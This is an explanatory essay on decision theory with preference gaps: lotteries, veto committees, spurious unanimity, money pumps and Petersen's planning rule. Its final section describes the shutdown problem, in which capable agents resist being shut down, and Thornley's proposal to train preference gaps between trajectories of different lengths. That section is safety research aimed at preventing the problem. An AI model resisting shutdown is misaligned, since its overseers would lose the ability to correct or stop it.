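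Personal Good implies that the shared lottery is better, and Negative Dominance implies that it is not. The argument began by assuming that the two lives are incomparable, so Tarsney and colleagues present the contradiction as an argument against incomparability. They think the other premises assume little. The lotteries are fairly ordinary, and if neither career is better for a person, it is hard to see why a world with two artists should be better or worse than a world with one of each.

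A reader who values equality might reply that the shared lottery's outcomes are better because they are more equal. Tarsney and colleagues suggest avoiding this complication by improving a life in the split lottery instead, so that Personal Good favours the less equal option. Another reply is that a world with an improved artist and an ordinary artist is better than a world with an ordinary artist and a banker, because it is better for one person and worse for nobody. That reasoning leads to cycles. The red, white and blue tickets produced a cycle when the columns were states, and the same cycle arises when the three columns are people.

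The argument extends beyond careers. Some philosophers hold that adding a person with a certain kind of life makes the world neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it exactly as good either. If we replace "banker" in the table with "does not exist", the two lotteries create the same conflict for this view. If we also replace the two individuals with whole groups of people, the argument applies to theories on which worlds are incomparable because one has more total welfare and the other more equality.

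### The two closed boxes with people as columns

Jacob Nebel described a related case in 2020, which Tarsney and colleagues distinguish from theirs. It involves no lottery:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Improved world | Banker+ | Artist+ |
| Ordinary world | Artist | Banker |

This has the structure of Hare's table, with people in place of states. The improved world seems better than the ordinary one, and a three-step argument supports this. Exchanging the two people's lives in the ordinary world should leave it equally good, since it doesn't matter who has which life. The improved world is better for both people than the exchanged one, because it gives each of them the same career, slightly improved. So the improved world is better than the ordinary one.

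Yet it isn't better for anyone. The first person has an improved banker's life instead of an artist's, the second has an improved artist's life instead of a banker's, and in each case the two lives are incomparable. The case therefore conflicts with the *Person-Affecting Restriction*, which allows one outcome to be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Nebel gives up that restriction, and Tarsney and colleagues agree.

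Nebel's case shows that the puzzle of the two boxes does not depend on uncertainty. The same conflict arises whenever incomparable things can be swapped between equally important positions, whether these are states or people. But giving up the Person-Affecting Restriction does not solve the puzzle of the two lotteries. That puzzle requires only Incomparability Transmission, which concerns worlds that differ in the life of a single person. Denying that the two people may exchange lives would not help either, because the lottery argument does not involve that exchange.

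### Which premise to give up

Defenders of incomparability could reject the argument without accepting that the artist's and banker's lives are comparable. Tarsney and colleagues concede that it would be odd if principles about lotteries determined how two lives compare, since the value of outcomes seems more basic than the value of lotteries over them. Lederman makes a similar point about Mira's puzzle with an analogy to money. We can easily tell which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more, and the difficulty of comparing two casino gambles gives us no reason to doubt that judgment. On this view, the puzzles are only modest evidence that everything is comparable.

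One of the two main premises must still be rejected, and Tarsney and colleagues think that Negative Dominance is the most natural one for people who accept incomparability to drop. The reasons people have for rejecting Personal Good have no obvious connection with incomparability. Some egalitarians care about how equal the actual outcome is, even when everyone's chances are good, and one might doubt that a person benefits from how life could have gone. Ralf Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, told them that he would instead give up Personal Good.

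Someone who thinks ethics is ultimately about individuals has a direct reason to drop Negative Dominance. The overall value of a world may only summarise how it goes for each person in it, so a rule that compares only overall values can leave out something that matters, such as the first person's better chances under the shared lottery.

The two principles also conflict in some infinite cases even when everything is comparable. In one example, the first group is a single person, who is certain to exist. Each group has a one-in-three chance of being the last, and otherwise a group twice as large follows. Under the first lottery, people in the last group have a welfare of −1 and everyone else has +1. If the sequence ends after groups of one, two and four, three people are at +1 and four at −1, so the total is −1, as it is wherever the sequence ends. The second lottery reverses the signs, so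 its total is always +1. But anyone who might exist would, if they existed, have a two-in-three chance of a good life under the first lottery and only a one-in-three chance under the second. Personal Good therefore implies that the first lottery is better, while Negative Dominance, combined with the view that a higher total is better, rules this out. So at least one of the principles has exceptions that have nothing to do with gaps.

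The principles that Schoenfield and Bales and colleagues use to defend refusing the dollar in the original dispute about the boxes entail Negative Dominance, so rejecting it means rejecting them too. Anyone who relies on those principles must therefore reject Personal Good or one of the background assumptions instead.

Tarsney and colleagues also propose a substitute that keeps some of the principle's appeal. According to *Supervaluational Negative Dominance*, one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ from one completion to another. The shared lottery meets this condition. On completions that rank the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, the world with two artists is better than either outcome of the split lottery, and on the other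 completions, the world with two bankers is better than either.

The Hard Game passes the corresponding test for preferences, since in every row of Mira's table at least one trade is above zero. Prospectism can never violate this weaker test in a choice between two gambles. If one gamble has the higher expected utility on a completion, at least one of its prizes must have more utility on that completion than some prize of the other gamble. A prospectist can therefore say that Negative Dominance seemed right only because it resembles this weaker principle, which is right.

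How much this lessens the problem depends on what a gap is. If gaps are vagueness, as John Broome holds, then it may be definite that one of the trades is better for Mira than what she has, but indefinite which one. That would give her a good reason to play, and Lederman finds this kind of explanation fairly palatable. But if Mira really has no ranking, there may be no fact about which trade is better for her, and no single completion describes her preferences. She would then have to prefer the game for some feature of the gamble as a whole, although she cares about gambles only for their prizes. Lederman regards that as a fetish that still needs explaining.

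## A committee that must agree on a box

None of a torn person's coherent completions is her own ranking, but in a committee each ranking can belong to a member. In 2019 the researcher John Wentworth proposed modelling an agent with preference gaps as a committee of several members who each maximise a utility function and can each veto any change to what the agent holds.

The idea came from asking whether an efficient financial market, which nobody can reliably exploit, must as a whole maximise some utility function. A later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, explains why it need not. Each trader has a utility function, but the preferences implied by their joint behaviour have gaps, because what the market will accept depends on the trades it has already made. Wentworth argued that any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as a market or committee of utility maximisers.

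Under the veto rule, the committee makes a change if it lowers no member's utility. Suppose the committee holds one of two prizes and its members rank them in opposite orders. Someone will veto a swap in either direction, and adding a dollar to the other prize won't change that member's mind. An outsider who saw only the committee's decisions would observe the behaviour that the small-improvement test is meant to detect.

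The committee differs from the prize-winner only in that it keeps the holiday it has, whereas she may choose either. This protects it from Peterson's weak money pump, because a committee that holds the ski week with a dollar will refuse the first swap, which is for the beach week. But if the committee holds neither holiday and has to pick one, the veto rule doesn't settle the choice, so something else must, such as which member speaks first.

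Wentworth's argument covered only choices without uncertainty. Mathematical economists had a similar interpretation of preferences over gambles. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that an incomplete preference relation can be interpreted as the rankings shared by every member of a family of complete ones, and that in some applications the decision maker consists of several agents. Its examples include environmental policy and healthcare, where analysts often rank one option above another only if nobody is worse off under it.

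### Two members and one dollar

A committee of two is enough to reproduce Hare's puzzle. Member 1 wants to ski and member 2 wants to go to the beach. They share whatever the committee holds, so both benefit from the dollar.

| | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Both members rank A+ above A and B+ above B, and they disagree about every comparison between a ski week and a beach week. The committee therefore has the same preferences and gaps as the prize-winner.

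Suppose it holds the plain box, with the beach week on heads and the ski week on tails, and can swap it for the sweetened box. If the coin is fair, each member compares:

keep the plain box: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

swap for the sweetened box: ½ × 11 + ½ × 1 = 6

Both gain by swapping, so neither objects. The result changes if the coin is biased and both members know it.

| Probability of heads | Member 1: keep, swap | Member 2: keep, swap | Result |
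|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | Swap |
| 52% | 4.8, 6.2 | 5.2, 5.8 | Swap |
| 60% | 4, 7 | 6, 5 | Member 2 vetoes |
| 90% | 1, 10 | 9, 2 | Member 2 vetoes |

If p is the probability of heads, swapping raises member 1's expected utility by 20p − 9 and member 2's by 11 − 20p. Neither number is negative as long as p lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range one member objects, and the committee turns down a certain dollar. (The earlier formula for uneven odds gives the same limits when one holiday leads the other by ten times the bonus.)

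At 60%, taking the box with the dollar lowers member 2's chance of a beach week from 60% to 40%. Member 2 loses 2 units of expected utility from this change and gains only 1 from the dollar. The committee therefore has a reason to pass up the dollar, even though an observer might think it is throwing money away.

For a committee, a strategy is dominated if another available plan is better for every member. Here the only other plan is to swap, which is worse for member 2. Rolling a die to decide wouldn't help, because any chance of swapping lowers member 2's expected utility. Refusing to swap is therefore not dominated, even though member 1 would gain 3 from the swap and member 2 would lose only 1. Given those figures, the two might be able to strike a bargain, but the offer doesn't include one.

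### Looking at the coin before voting

Now suppose the coin is fair again, but the members see how it landed before they vote.

If the coin landed heads, the plain box holds the beach week. Swapping would raise member 1 from 0 to 11 and lower member 2 from 10 to 1, so member 2 vetoes. If it landed tails, the positions are reversed and member 1 vetoes. The committee keeps the plain box in both cases.

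Each veto makes sense by itself. But before the toss, looking and then voting gives each member an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 5. Agreeing to swap whatever the coin shows would be worth 6 to each. The policy of looking and then voting is therefore dominated, although neither of the two refusals it leads to is dominated.

The information adds two policies to the two that were available before:

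| Policy | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 5 | 5 |
| Always swap | 6 | 6 |
| Swap only on heads | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Swap only on tails | 0.5 | 10.5 |

Either member, if deciding alone, would want to see the coin, because it would raise their expected utility from 6 to 10.5. But each member has a veto, so neither of the new policies that seeing the coin makes possible can win approval. Once the members have seen the coin, they also no longer agree to swap.

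This could not happen to a single expected utility maximiser. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) describe a common principle in decision theory, which they trace to Savage. It holds that more information is never unwelcome, as long as getting it doesn't change the available options and the agent will reason correctly. Such an agent can always do what she would have done without the information. The committee loses this ability once the coin shows heads, because member 2 then has no reason to cooperate.

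The members would even pay 90 cents to keep the coin covered while they vote, because each could then expect 5.1 instead of 5. They can safely look afterwards, since any member can veto reversing the swap, just as any member could have vetoed the swap itself. On heads, for example, member 2 would like the plain box back, but member 1 won't give up the ski week.

The trouble comes from packing the two holidays into boxes, because the only way to give one member a favourite holiday is then to take away the other's. With Doody's two buttons, the members could move each holiday between heads and tails separately. They could look at the coin, push whichever button gave them the missing holiday, and have both the ski week and the beach week. Each would get 10, and neither would have reason to object.

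### Which theory the committee follows

When the odds are even, a committee that votes on gambles reaches the prospectist's verdict about the two boxes. Each member's utility function is a coherent completion of the committee's preferences, and the sweetened box has the higher expected utility under both functions. Adding a third member whose utilities averaged the other two's would make no difference, because that member would approve of every change they both approve of. By the same reasoning, a committee whose members had different exchange rates for marbles and matchsticks could accept Lederman's Hard Game while vetoing each of its trades.

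The committee's choices match prospectism most closely when there are only two options and the members agree. When they disagree, prospectism permits both boxes and the committee keeps the one it has. With three options, the committee can even keep one that prospectism forbids. Suppose it holds the soured flip, a coin toss between the two holidays with a fee worth 0.1. The flip is worth 4.9 to each member. Member 2 would veto exchanging it for the ski week, and member 1 would veto exchanging it for the beach week, so the committee keeps the flip even though neither member ranks it first. Prospectism forbids the flip, but the committee's pairwise votes follow the more lenient rule, which permits it.

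Voting on known outcomes gives the deferentialist's reason for refusing. Of deferentialism's assignments of completions to states, the one most favourable to the plain box uses member 2's utilities on heads and member 1's on tails:

plain box: ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10

sweetened box: ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

In each state, this assignment uses only the preferences of the member who would veto the swap. The assignment looked peculiar in the prize-winner's case, but it makes some sense for the committee, where the coin changes which member would veto the swap without changing anyone's tastes.

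The committee also behaves as deferentialism requires when there is only one closed box. If it can add a dollar to a box it already holds, no member objects, however the coin lands. With two boxes, its behavior matches deferentialism less closely, because deferentialism permits either box, while a committee that sees the coin keeps whichever box it started with.

A prospectist will point out that refusing in both states lowers each member's expected utility by one unit. This objection is stronger than any available against the prize-winner, because here there are people who would have been better served. The deferentialist can answer that "better for every member" is true only before the coin is visible. After it has landed, refusing has always left one member with 10 instead of 1.

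### Two disagreements that cancel

So far the members have agreed about the coin. Suppose now that member 1 gives heads a probability of 0.6, while member 2 gives tails a probability of 0.6. Each believes the other box probably contains the holiday they want. To test how strongly this favors swapping, suppose also that the other box no longer contains the dollar and that swapping costs the committee a dollar.

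keep the plain box: 0.4 × 10 = 4

pay a dollar and swap: 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5

Both members get these figures, so both vote to pay. No single probability of heads could justify both votes, because member 1 gains from the exchange only if heads has a probability above 0.55, and member 2 only if it is below 0.45. If the coin is fair, the exchange lowers each member's expected payoff from 5 to 4.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement, in which people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it, *spurious unanimity*. In Mongin's general example, two people rank a pair of outcomes in opposite orders and disagree about which of two events is more likely, so they prefer the same act. The two boxes without the dollar have the same structure. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* mentions two sides that agree to go to war because each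 is confident.

Mongin (1997) illustrates the point with a bridge between a poor country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life, and welcome that. The others expect it to bring a little convenience while leaving their traditions intact, which is what they want. Everyone therefore wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a case for paying for it. The organisation needs reasons, a bare preference isn't one, and the reasons behind these preferences conflict.

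Mongin shows that such cases are not rare. In Savage's theory, if two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes differently, they agree spuriously on infinitely many choices. This affects whether a committee can replace its votes with a single probability function and a single utility function. Mongin had already proved that, under certain technical conditions, it cannot do so unless one member dictates the probabilities or the utilities. If the committee must meet a stronger requirement to respect unanimity, it cannot do so at all. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces similar impossibility results for groups with imprecise probabilities to the same cause, a disagreement in taste that cancels a disagreement in belief. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reports that spurious unanimity has led some researchers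 to adopt a weaker unanimity axiom.

Members who talk to one another may notice the problem. If member 1 knows that member 2 wants the beach, then member 2's willingness to pay for the swap shows that member 2 considers tails likely, perhaps because member 2 has evidence that member 1 lacks. Mongin gives an example of how much such opinions can reveal. Two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn of black balls and very few white ones. An observer who sees neither ball asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably even. Someone who has drawn white will say no, since the other person probably drew black. If both say no, the observer can conclude that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

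Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot keep disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge. If the committee's members began with the same view of the coin, the committee should therefore stop voting to pay a dollar after enough discussion. It can still vote to pay if the members started with different views.

The original vote for the sweetened box seems easier to defend, since both members accept that the coin is fair. Mongin considers a restricted principle under which a unanimous preference is compelling only when people agree on both the probabilities and the ranking of outcomes behind it. Read strictly, this excludes the committee's vote too, because one member prefers skiing and the other prefers the beach. But at even odds that difference doesn't affect the result. Each member has the same chance of a favourite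 holiday with either box, so both have the same reason to swap, which is the extra dollar. At 52% they still have that reason, but swapping also makes skiing more likely, which gives member 1 a second reason to swap and member 2 a small reason not to.

### Agreement before and after the result is known

Welfare economists have long disputed which of the committee's two votes should count. Under the *Pareto principle*, society should respect unanimous individual preferences. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain, those preferences may be *ex ante*, formed before the uncertainty is resolved, or *ex post*, formed afterwards. The committee is unanimous ex ante when it votes on closed boxes with a fair coin, but divided ex post.

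Mongin describes an ex post school that rejects the ex ante principle and keeps the ex post one. Its members worry mainly about people with different beliefs. Mongin thinks they would not object to the ex ante vote where everyone accepts the same probabilities, as with a fair coin. They would reject the vote to pay a dollar and could accept the vote to take one.

Critics of the school, including John Broome, reply that uncertainty never fully resolves. The outcomes in a decision table are themselves gambles. A ski week might be snowy or wet, for example, and the members' utilities for it already average over the weather. This criticism also applies to deferentialism, because the prize-winner would learn which voucher she had by opening the boxes, but not how the week would go.

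Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject ex ante unanimity even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In their practical example, a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties in 2009 because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

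Their main argument uses a simpler case. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives both of them one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second leaves one child with perfect sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65). A fair coin determines which child does better.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility for each child |
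|---|---|---|---|
| First medicine: Adam, Bill | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second medicine: Adam, Bill | 1, 0.65 | 0.65, 1 | 0.825 |

The second medicine is better in expectation for both children. But Teresa rightly gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, and she would choose the first medicine if she knew how the coin had landed, whichever way that was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that she should therefore choose it now. They rely on a *Principle of Full Information*: if someone knows that she would rightly rank two options a certain way in every state, she should already rank them that way. A guardian who knew only the odds would favour the second medicine for either child, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discount that advice because Teresa can work out that fully informed guardians would disagree with each other.

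This closely resembles deferentialism, but it doesn't support the committee's refusal, because Teresa has a definite preference in each state and the committee has a gap. Under an extension of the principle, she should prefer one option to another if, with full information, she might disprefer the second but would never disprefer the first. Applying that rule to someone with gaps would lead to the circle of red, white and blue tickets.

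Moreover, someone who judged the boxes by Teresa's standards would take the sweetened one. Assume that the two members' utilities are comparable, and look at who ends up with what:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box: member 1, member 2 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| Sweetened box: member 1, member 2 | 11, 1 | 1, 11 |

In both states, the sweetened box leaves the worse-off member with 1 instead of 0 and the better-off member with 11 instead of 10. An impartial egalitarian would prefer it both before and after learning how the coin landed. Only the veto gives the opposite answer, because it lets any member who would lose by the change block it, no matter how well off that member already is. So judging by final outcomes differs from requiring unanimity about them.

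*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) gives a case where the ex ante principle is harder to resist than with Adam and Bill. Without medicine, one person on island A will die, a thousand people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. A ship's captain wants to minimise total harm, but thinks that small harms should not be added up to outweigh a much greater one. The captain would therefore help B before A and C before B, but A before C.

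In the fog, the captain can't tell which pair of islands is within reach. The nearer and farther islands are equally likely to be A and B, B and C, or C and A. In every case, the captain's priorities favour the farther island. Yet each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue either way, and going to the farther island would give them all a stressful wait. Kowalczyk describes applying the ex ante principle as reading the table row by row, with a row for each group of people, and applying the rival principle as reading it column by column.

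Adam and Bill's guardians would find the second medicine attractive only if its possible benefit is worth the risk. The islanders don't have to weigh one outcome against another, since their chances are the same under both plans and only the delay differs. The committee members are in the same position if the coin is fair, so even an extremely cautious member would vote for the sweetened box.

In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Caspar Hare (2016) defends the ex ante side. He argues that you may do what is best in expectation for everybody, and that moral theories that sometimes forbid this are mistaken. He starts from dealings with one person, where acting in that person's expected interests is fine, and adds that many such dealings may together make up a dealing with a group. If Teresa could treat Adam alone, for instance, she could give him the gamble for his sake. She could then do the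 same for Bill, and the two treatments together would amount to the second medicine.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept the first part of this. They say their argument does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake, because full information would then favour the gamble on one result of the coin and the safe treatment on the other. They could still resist the second part, because Teresa objects to inequality between Adam and Bill, which the combined treatment guarantees and treating Adam alone does not create.

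That reply doesn't work for a committee that merely represents one person's divided mind. The prize-winner's taste for skiing and her taste for the beach are not separate people, so she treats no one unfairly if she satisfies one at the expense of the other. She can say that both tastes are hers and that, until she sees how the coin landed, both give her reason to prefer the sweetened box.

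## A committee that faces many offers: dominated strategies, contracts and precommitment

So far, the agent has faced the choice between the boxes only once. An agent with preference gaps may face a series of offers, and choices that are each permissible can together form a *dominated strategy*. For a single agent, this is a plan that is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another available plan.

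### Two swaps and a missing dollar

Suppose the prize-winner holds the sweetened box and judges options state by state, as the Never Worse Principle allows. A trader offers to swap it for the plain box, and then to swap the plain box for a third box, which is the same as the sweetened one but without the dollar. All the boxes stay closed.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box, at the start | A+ | B+ |
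| Plain box, after one swap | B | A |
| Unsweetened copy, after two swaps | A | B |

Each swap gives her the other holiday, however the coin landed, so she has a gap in both columns each time and may accept both offers. But the last row is the first row without the dollar, so if she accepts both, she ends up a dollar poorer in every state.

This resembles Peterson's weak money pump, although here nobody charges a fee and she never sees which holiday she has. With a fair coin, prospectism avoids this pump because it forbids the first swap. But if heads has a 60% probability and her gap is wide enough, each swap is best on some completion, so prospectism permits both.

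She could protect herself by keeping what she has whenever she is torn, as the committee does. But that rule has its own drawback when several offers arrive.

### Two refusals that hurt both members

Suppose the committee will receive two offers, each to swap a plain box for a sweetened one. Each pair of boxes has its own coin, which lands heads with probability 0.6 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second. Assume also that the prizes add in value, so member 1 would enjoy a second ski week as much as the first.

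At the first offer member 2 vetoes, as before at these odds. At the second the positions are reversed, and member 1 vetoes. The members' total expected utilities are:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 4 + 6 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Accept only the first | 7 + 6 = 13 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Accept only the second | 4 + 5 = 9 | 6 + 7 = 13 |
| Accept both | 7 + 5 = 12 | 5 + 7 = 12 |

Neither refusal is dominated by itself, but refusing both is worse for each member than accepting both.

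If the offers came as a package, both members would vote for it. When they come one after the other, foresight alone does not get both accepted. Member 2 would let the first swap through only if member 1 would then let the second through. But once the second offer arrives, member 1 has nothing to gain by cooperating and will veto it. Member 2 can predict this and so vetoes the first swap.

### Contracts that give up a veto

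In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee have a reason to sign a contract in advance. Each member gives up its veto over some offers in return for the other giving up its veto over different ones. In this example, member 2 would allow the first swap and member 1 would allow the second, so each would get 12 instead of 10.

The members need not be sure which offers are coming. Suppose the first is certain but the second has only a probability r of arriving. The contract then changes their expected totals as follows:

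member 1: 3 − r

member 2: 3r − 1

Member 1 always gains from the contract, and member 2 gains if r is greater than one third. If r is only 20%, member 2 would lose 0.4 units, but the members can fix this by drawing lots. For example, member 2 could agree to give up the first veto only if a fair coin lands heads, while member 1 still gives up the second veto outright. Member 1 then gains ½ × 3 − 0.2 = 1.3, and member 2 gains 0.6 − ½ × 1 = 0.1, so both will sign.

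These contracts make the committee act as if it had fixed how much each member counts. If member 1 has weight w and member 2 has weight 1 − w, the first swap raises the weighted sum of their utilities when 3w is greater than 1 − w, so when w is above one quarter. The second swap raises it when w is below three quarters. Accepting both swaps is therefore consistent with any w between one quarter and three quarters. Deciding the first swap by lot is consistent only with a w of exactly one quarter, because at any other weight either accepting or refusing the swap would give a higher total.

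When the members can choose between plans by lot, the combinations of expected utility they can reach form a convex shape (one with no dents). If no available plan is better for every member than the one they have chosen, their plan lies on the shape's outer edge, and some set of weights on the members' utilities ranks it at least as high as every other plan. The weighted total is a utility function that ranks every pair of plans. In general, then, a committee that signs every contract its members want ends up acting like a single expected utility maximiser. The more varied the offers it expects, the fewer sets of weights fit its choices.

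A contract also solves the committee's problem in the case where members saw the result of a single fair coin toss before voting. Before the toss, member 2 can agree to give up its veto if the coin lands heads, in return for member 1 giving up its veto if it lands tails. This raises each member's expected utility from 5 to 6. The members don't need a separate lottery, since the toss already determines who makes the sacrifice.

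On heads, member 1 gains 11 and member 2 loses 9, so the swap raises the weighted total if w is above 0.45. On tails, it does so if w is below 0.55. With equal weights, the committee now chooses whichever week comes with an extra dollar, ski or beach, even when it can see both options. Since a dollar now settles its choice, the committee no longer has a gap by the small-improvement test.

The contract has to be binding, because member 2 would want to break it if the coin landed heads. The members should also base it on shared estimates of which offers will come. If their estimates differ, they may sign a contract that looks good to each of them only because one of them is wrong. The same kind of mistake led them to vote to pay for a swap.

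### The short-sighted veto

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the committee's losses show that gaps are unstable, because an agent that avoids dominated strategies will end up maximising a utility function. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. Thornley has also objected that their argument about the committee depends on an unstated rule for making choices in sequence.

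Sami Petersen (2023), who is not the Peterson of the weak money pump, develops the objection in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. On Petersen's reading, Wentworth and Lorell's agent looks only one step ahead, treating some prospect as the default and leaving it only for something it prefers. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences could avoid the dominated plan by following a different rule, so the loss comes from the rule and not from the gaps.

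The outcome can depend on whether the committee consists of separate parties. A single person with the same gaps in their preferences can compare the four plans in the table, rule out refusing both, and act accordingly. Two members with vetoes can make the same comparison and still fail to act on it, because neither can trust the other. Petersen stresses that an agent made of negotiating subagents differs from a single agent with incomplete preferences. Wentworth replies that the difference should not affect behaviour, because if subagents would trade with one another, a single agent with the corresponding preferences would commit in advance to acting as they would.

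In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) raises another difficulty for rules that favour the status quo: some sets of options have no obvious status quo. The committee faced this problem when it held neither holiday and had to pick one. Thornley's remedy for money pumps is *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. A resolute prize-winner who plans to swap the sweetened box for the plain one and then stop will turn down the third box.

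Gustafsson and others consider resolute choice irrational, because what an agent prefers now should not depend on what happened earlier. Thornley answers that this hardly matters to someone designing an artificial agent. The designer needs to know only whether an agent can make a plan and keep to it, and it can. This is a good answer for an engineer, but it doesn't settle whether the prize-winner is rational.

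### A rule for planning with gaps

Petersen's own rule does not require an agent to act against its present preferences. *Dynamic Strong Maximality* works in two stages:

1. Find the plans that are acceptable now, by removing every plan that the agent disprefers to another one, and then every plan that ties with one already removed.
2. Among the plans that remain, choose any that was not strictly worse than another available plan at an earlier stage.

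The second stage only decides between options that are tied or have a preferential gap between them. After her first swap, the prize-winner can end up with either the plain box or the unsweetened copy, both of which are acceptable to her. But the copy is worse than the sweetened box she started with, so the rule excludes it and she keeps the plain box.

Petersen distinguishes two ways an agent can fail. It is *exploitable* if its preferences can force it into a sure loss, and it fails to be *opportunistic* if its preferences merely permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The chain of box swaps is a failure of the second kind. The theorems cover several situations:

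| What the agent faces | What Petersen proves |
|---|---|
| No chance events, and no ability to look ahead | Its preferences never force it into a sure loss |
| No chance events, and a known set of future choices | It never ends up with something worse than it could have had |
| Chance events whose probabilities do not depend on its later plans | It keeps to plans that were acceptable at the start, even if it plans afresh at every step |
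| Chance events in general | It achieves the best that is feasible if it reasons backwards from its last choice |

The last three results assume that the agent knows what choices it may face, or at least has probabilities for them. The theorems do not depend on the number of choices, so they are not open to Wentworth's objection that small examples leave out most of the trades a real agent might be offered.

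For choices under uncertainty, Petersen represents the agent by precise probabilities and a set of utility functions, so the agent in effect prefers a gamble that does better on every function in the set. Such an agent must take the sweetened box at even odds, so the results for chance events do not cover a prize-winner who refuses it. The chain of swaps is still covered, because she learns nothing about the coin along the way and we can treat the three boxes as three fixed prizes.

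The theorems also help answer Doody's charge that the Never Worse Principle leads to intransitive preferences and so to money pumps. Petersen's proofs do not assume transitivity. They need only *Suzumura consistency*, which forbids any circle of options in which each is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. The preferences in the example with two buttons contain no such circle, because neither of the two boxes is at least as good as the other. If the prize-winner foresees all the swaps, she will keep the sweetened box. The red, white and blue tickets do form a circle of strict preferences, so the theorems offer no protection against money pumps there.

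### Does the rule settle the gaps at the start?

A single person with the committee's preferences who receives the two offers and follows Petersen's rule may accept both or only one. If she refuses the first, she has to accept the second, and from then on she acts like someone who prefers to swap, although she would be torn about the second offer if it were the only one.

In the discussion of Petersen's essay, Wentworth treats this as the main weakness of the rule. The agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen calls it *trammelling* when repeated choices make an agent with incomplete preferences act as if its preferences were complete. Wentworth objects that the rule makes trammelling happen all at once instead of preventing it.

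Petersen answers by distinguishing what an agent may choose, must choose and actually chooses. Imagine a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that does not show that it preferred the hay. If we put it back at the start, it might go to the water. Similarly, the person with two offers could have chosen any of three plans, and no single weighting of the members' utilities would rank all three at the top.

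Petersen and Wentworth each seem to be right about their own question. Petersen's rule leaves the agent free at the outset, which is enough to show that the agent has no hidden complete ranking. Wentworth wants to know how the agent will behave later, and by then its plan may have removed that freedom. If a designer needs the gap in the agent's preferences to last, showing that the first choice was arbitrary will not be enough. Petersen accepts this and says that the freedom is only one of the things such a designer needs.

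The argument about the mule is conceptual, and it applies only when the agent can foresee its choices. Petersen proves limits on how far trammelling can go for agents that meet options they had not imagined. Suppose the prize-winner trades a ski week plus a dollar for a beach week, expecting no further offers. A trader then offers her a ski week without the dollar. The extended rule forbids her to take an option if she knows she could have had a better one earlier, so she must keep the beach week despite her gap between the two holidays. She needs a good memory to follow this rule, but not foresight.

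Petersen shows that this never happens if no new prizes appear. If new prizes do appear, the agent can still choose among the best prizes of each *comparability class*, a set of prizes that it can compare with one another but with nothing outside the set. The proof assumes that there are no chance events and that both preferences and comparability are transitive. Comparability is not transitive for the prize-winner. She can compare a plain ski week with a ski week plus ten thousand dollars, and the latter with a beach week, but not the plain ski week with the beach week. The guarantee suits agents who, when they cannot compare two prizes, still cannot compare them after a bonus of any size is added to one.

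A commenter on Petersen's essay gives an example in which favouring the status quo loses a free gain. A committee holds a ski week, which it can swap for a beach week, and it can then swap the beach week for a ski week plus a dollar. Member 1 vetoes the first swap because member 2 would veto the second, so both miss out on the dollar. Petersen's rule would let a single agent end with the beach week or the ski week plus a dollar, but not with the original ski week. The commenter worries that this gives the agent a reason to cross the preferential gap between the ski week and the beach week, since it must avoid ending where it started. If the gap was meant to keep the agent from crossing, the rule defeats that purpose.

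### Lives of different lengths

This worry matters because Thornley proposes giving artificial agents gaps for such a purpose. The *shutdown problem* is how to ensure that an agent capable of resisting shutdown never does so. According to two theorems that Thornley cites, an agent that meets some mild conditions, including complete preferences, will rarely lack a preference about when it is shut down. A gap between early and late shutdown could help, whereas a tie would be too fragile.

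The proposal is to train agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

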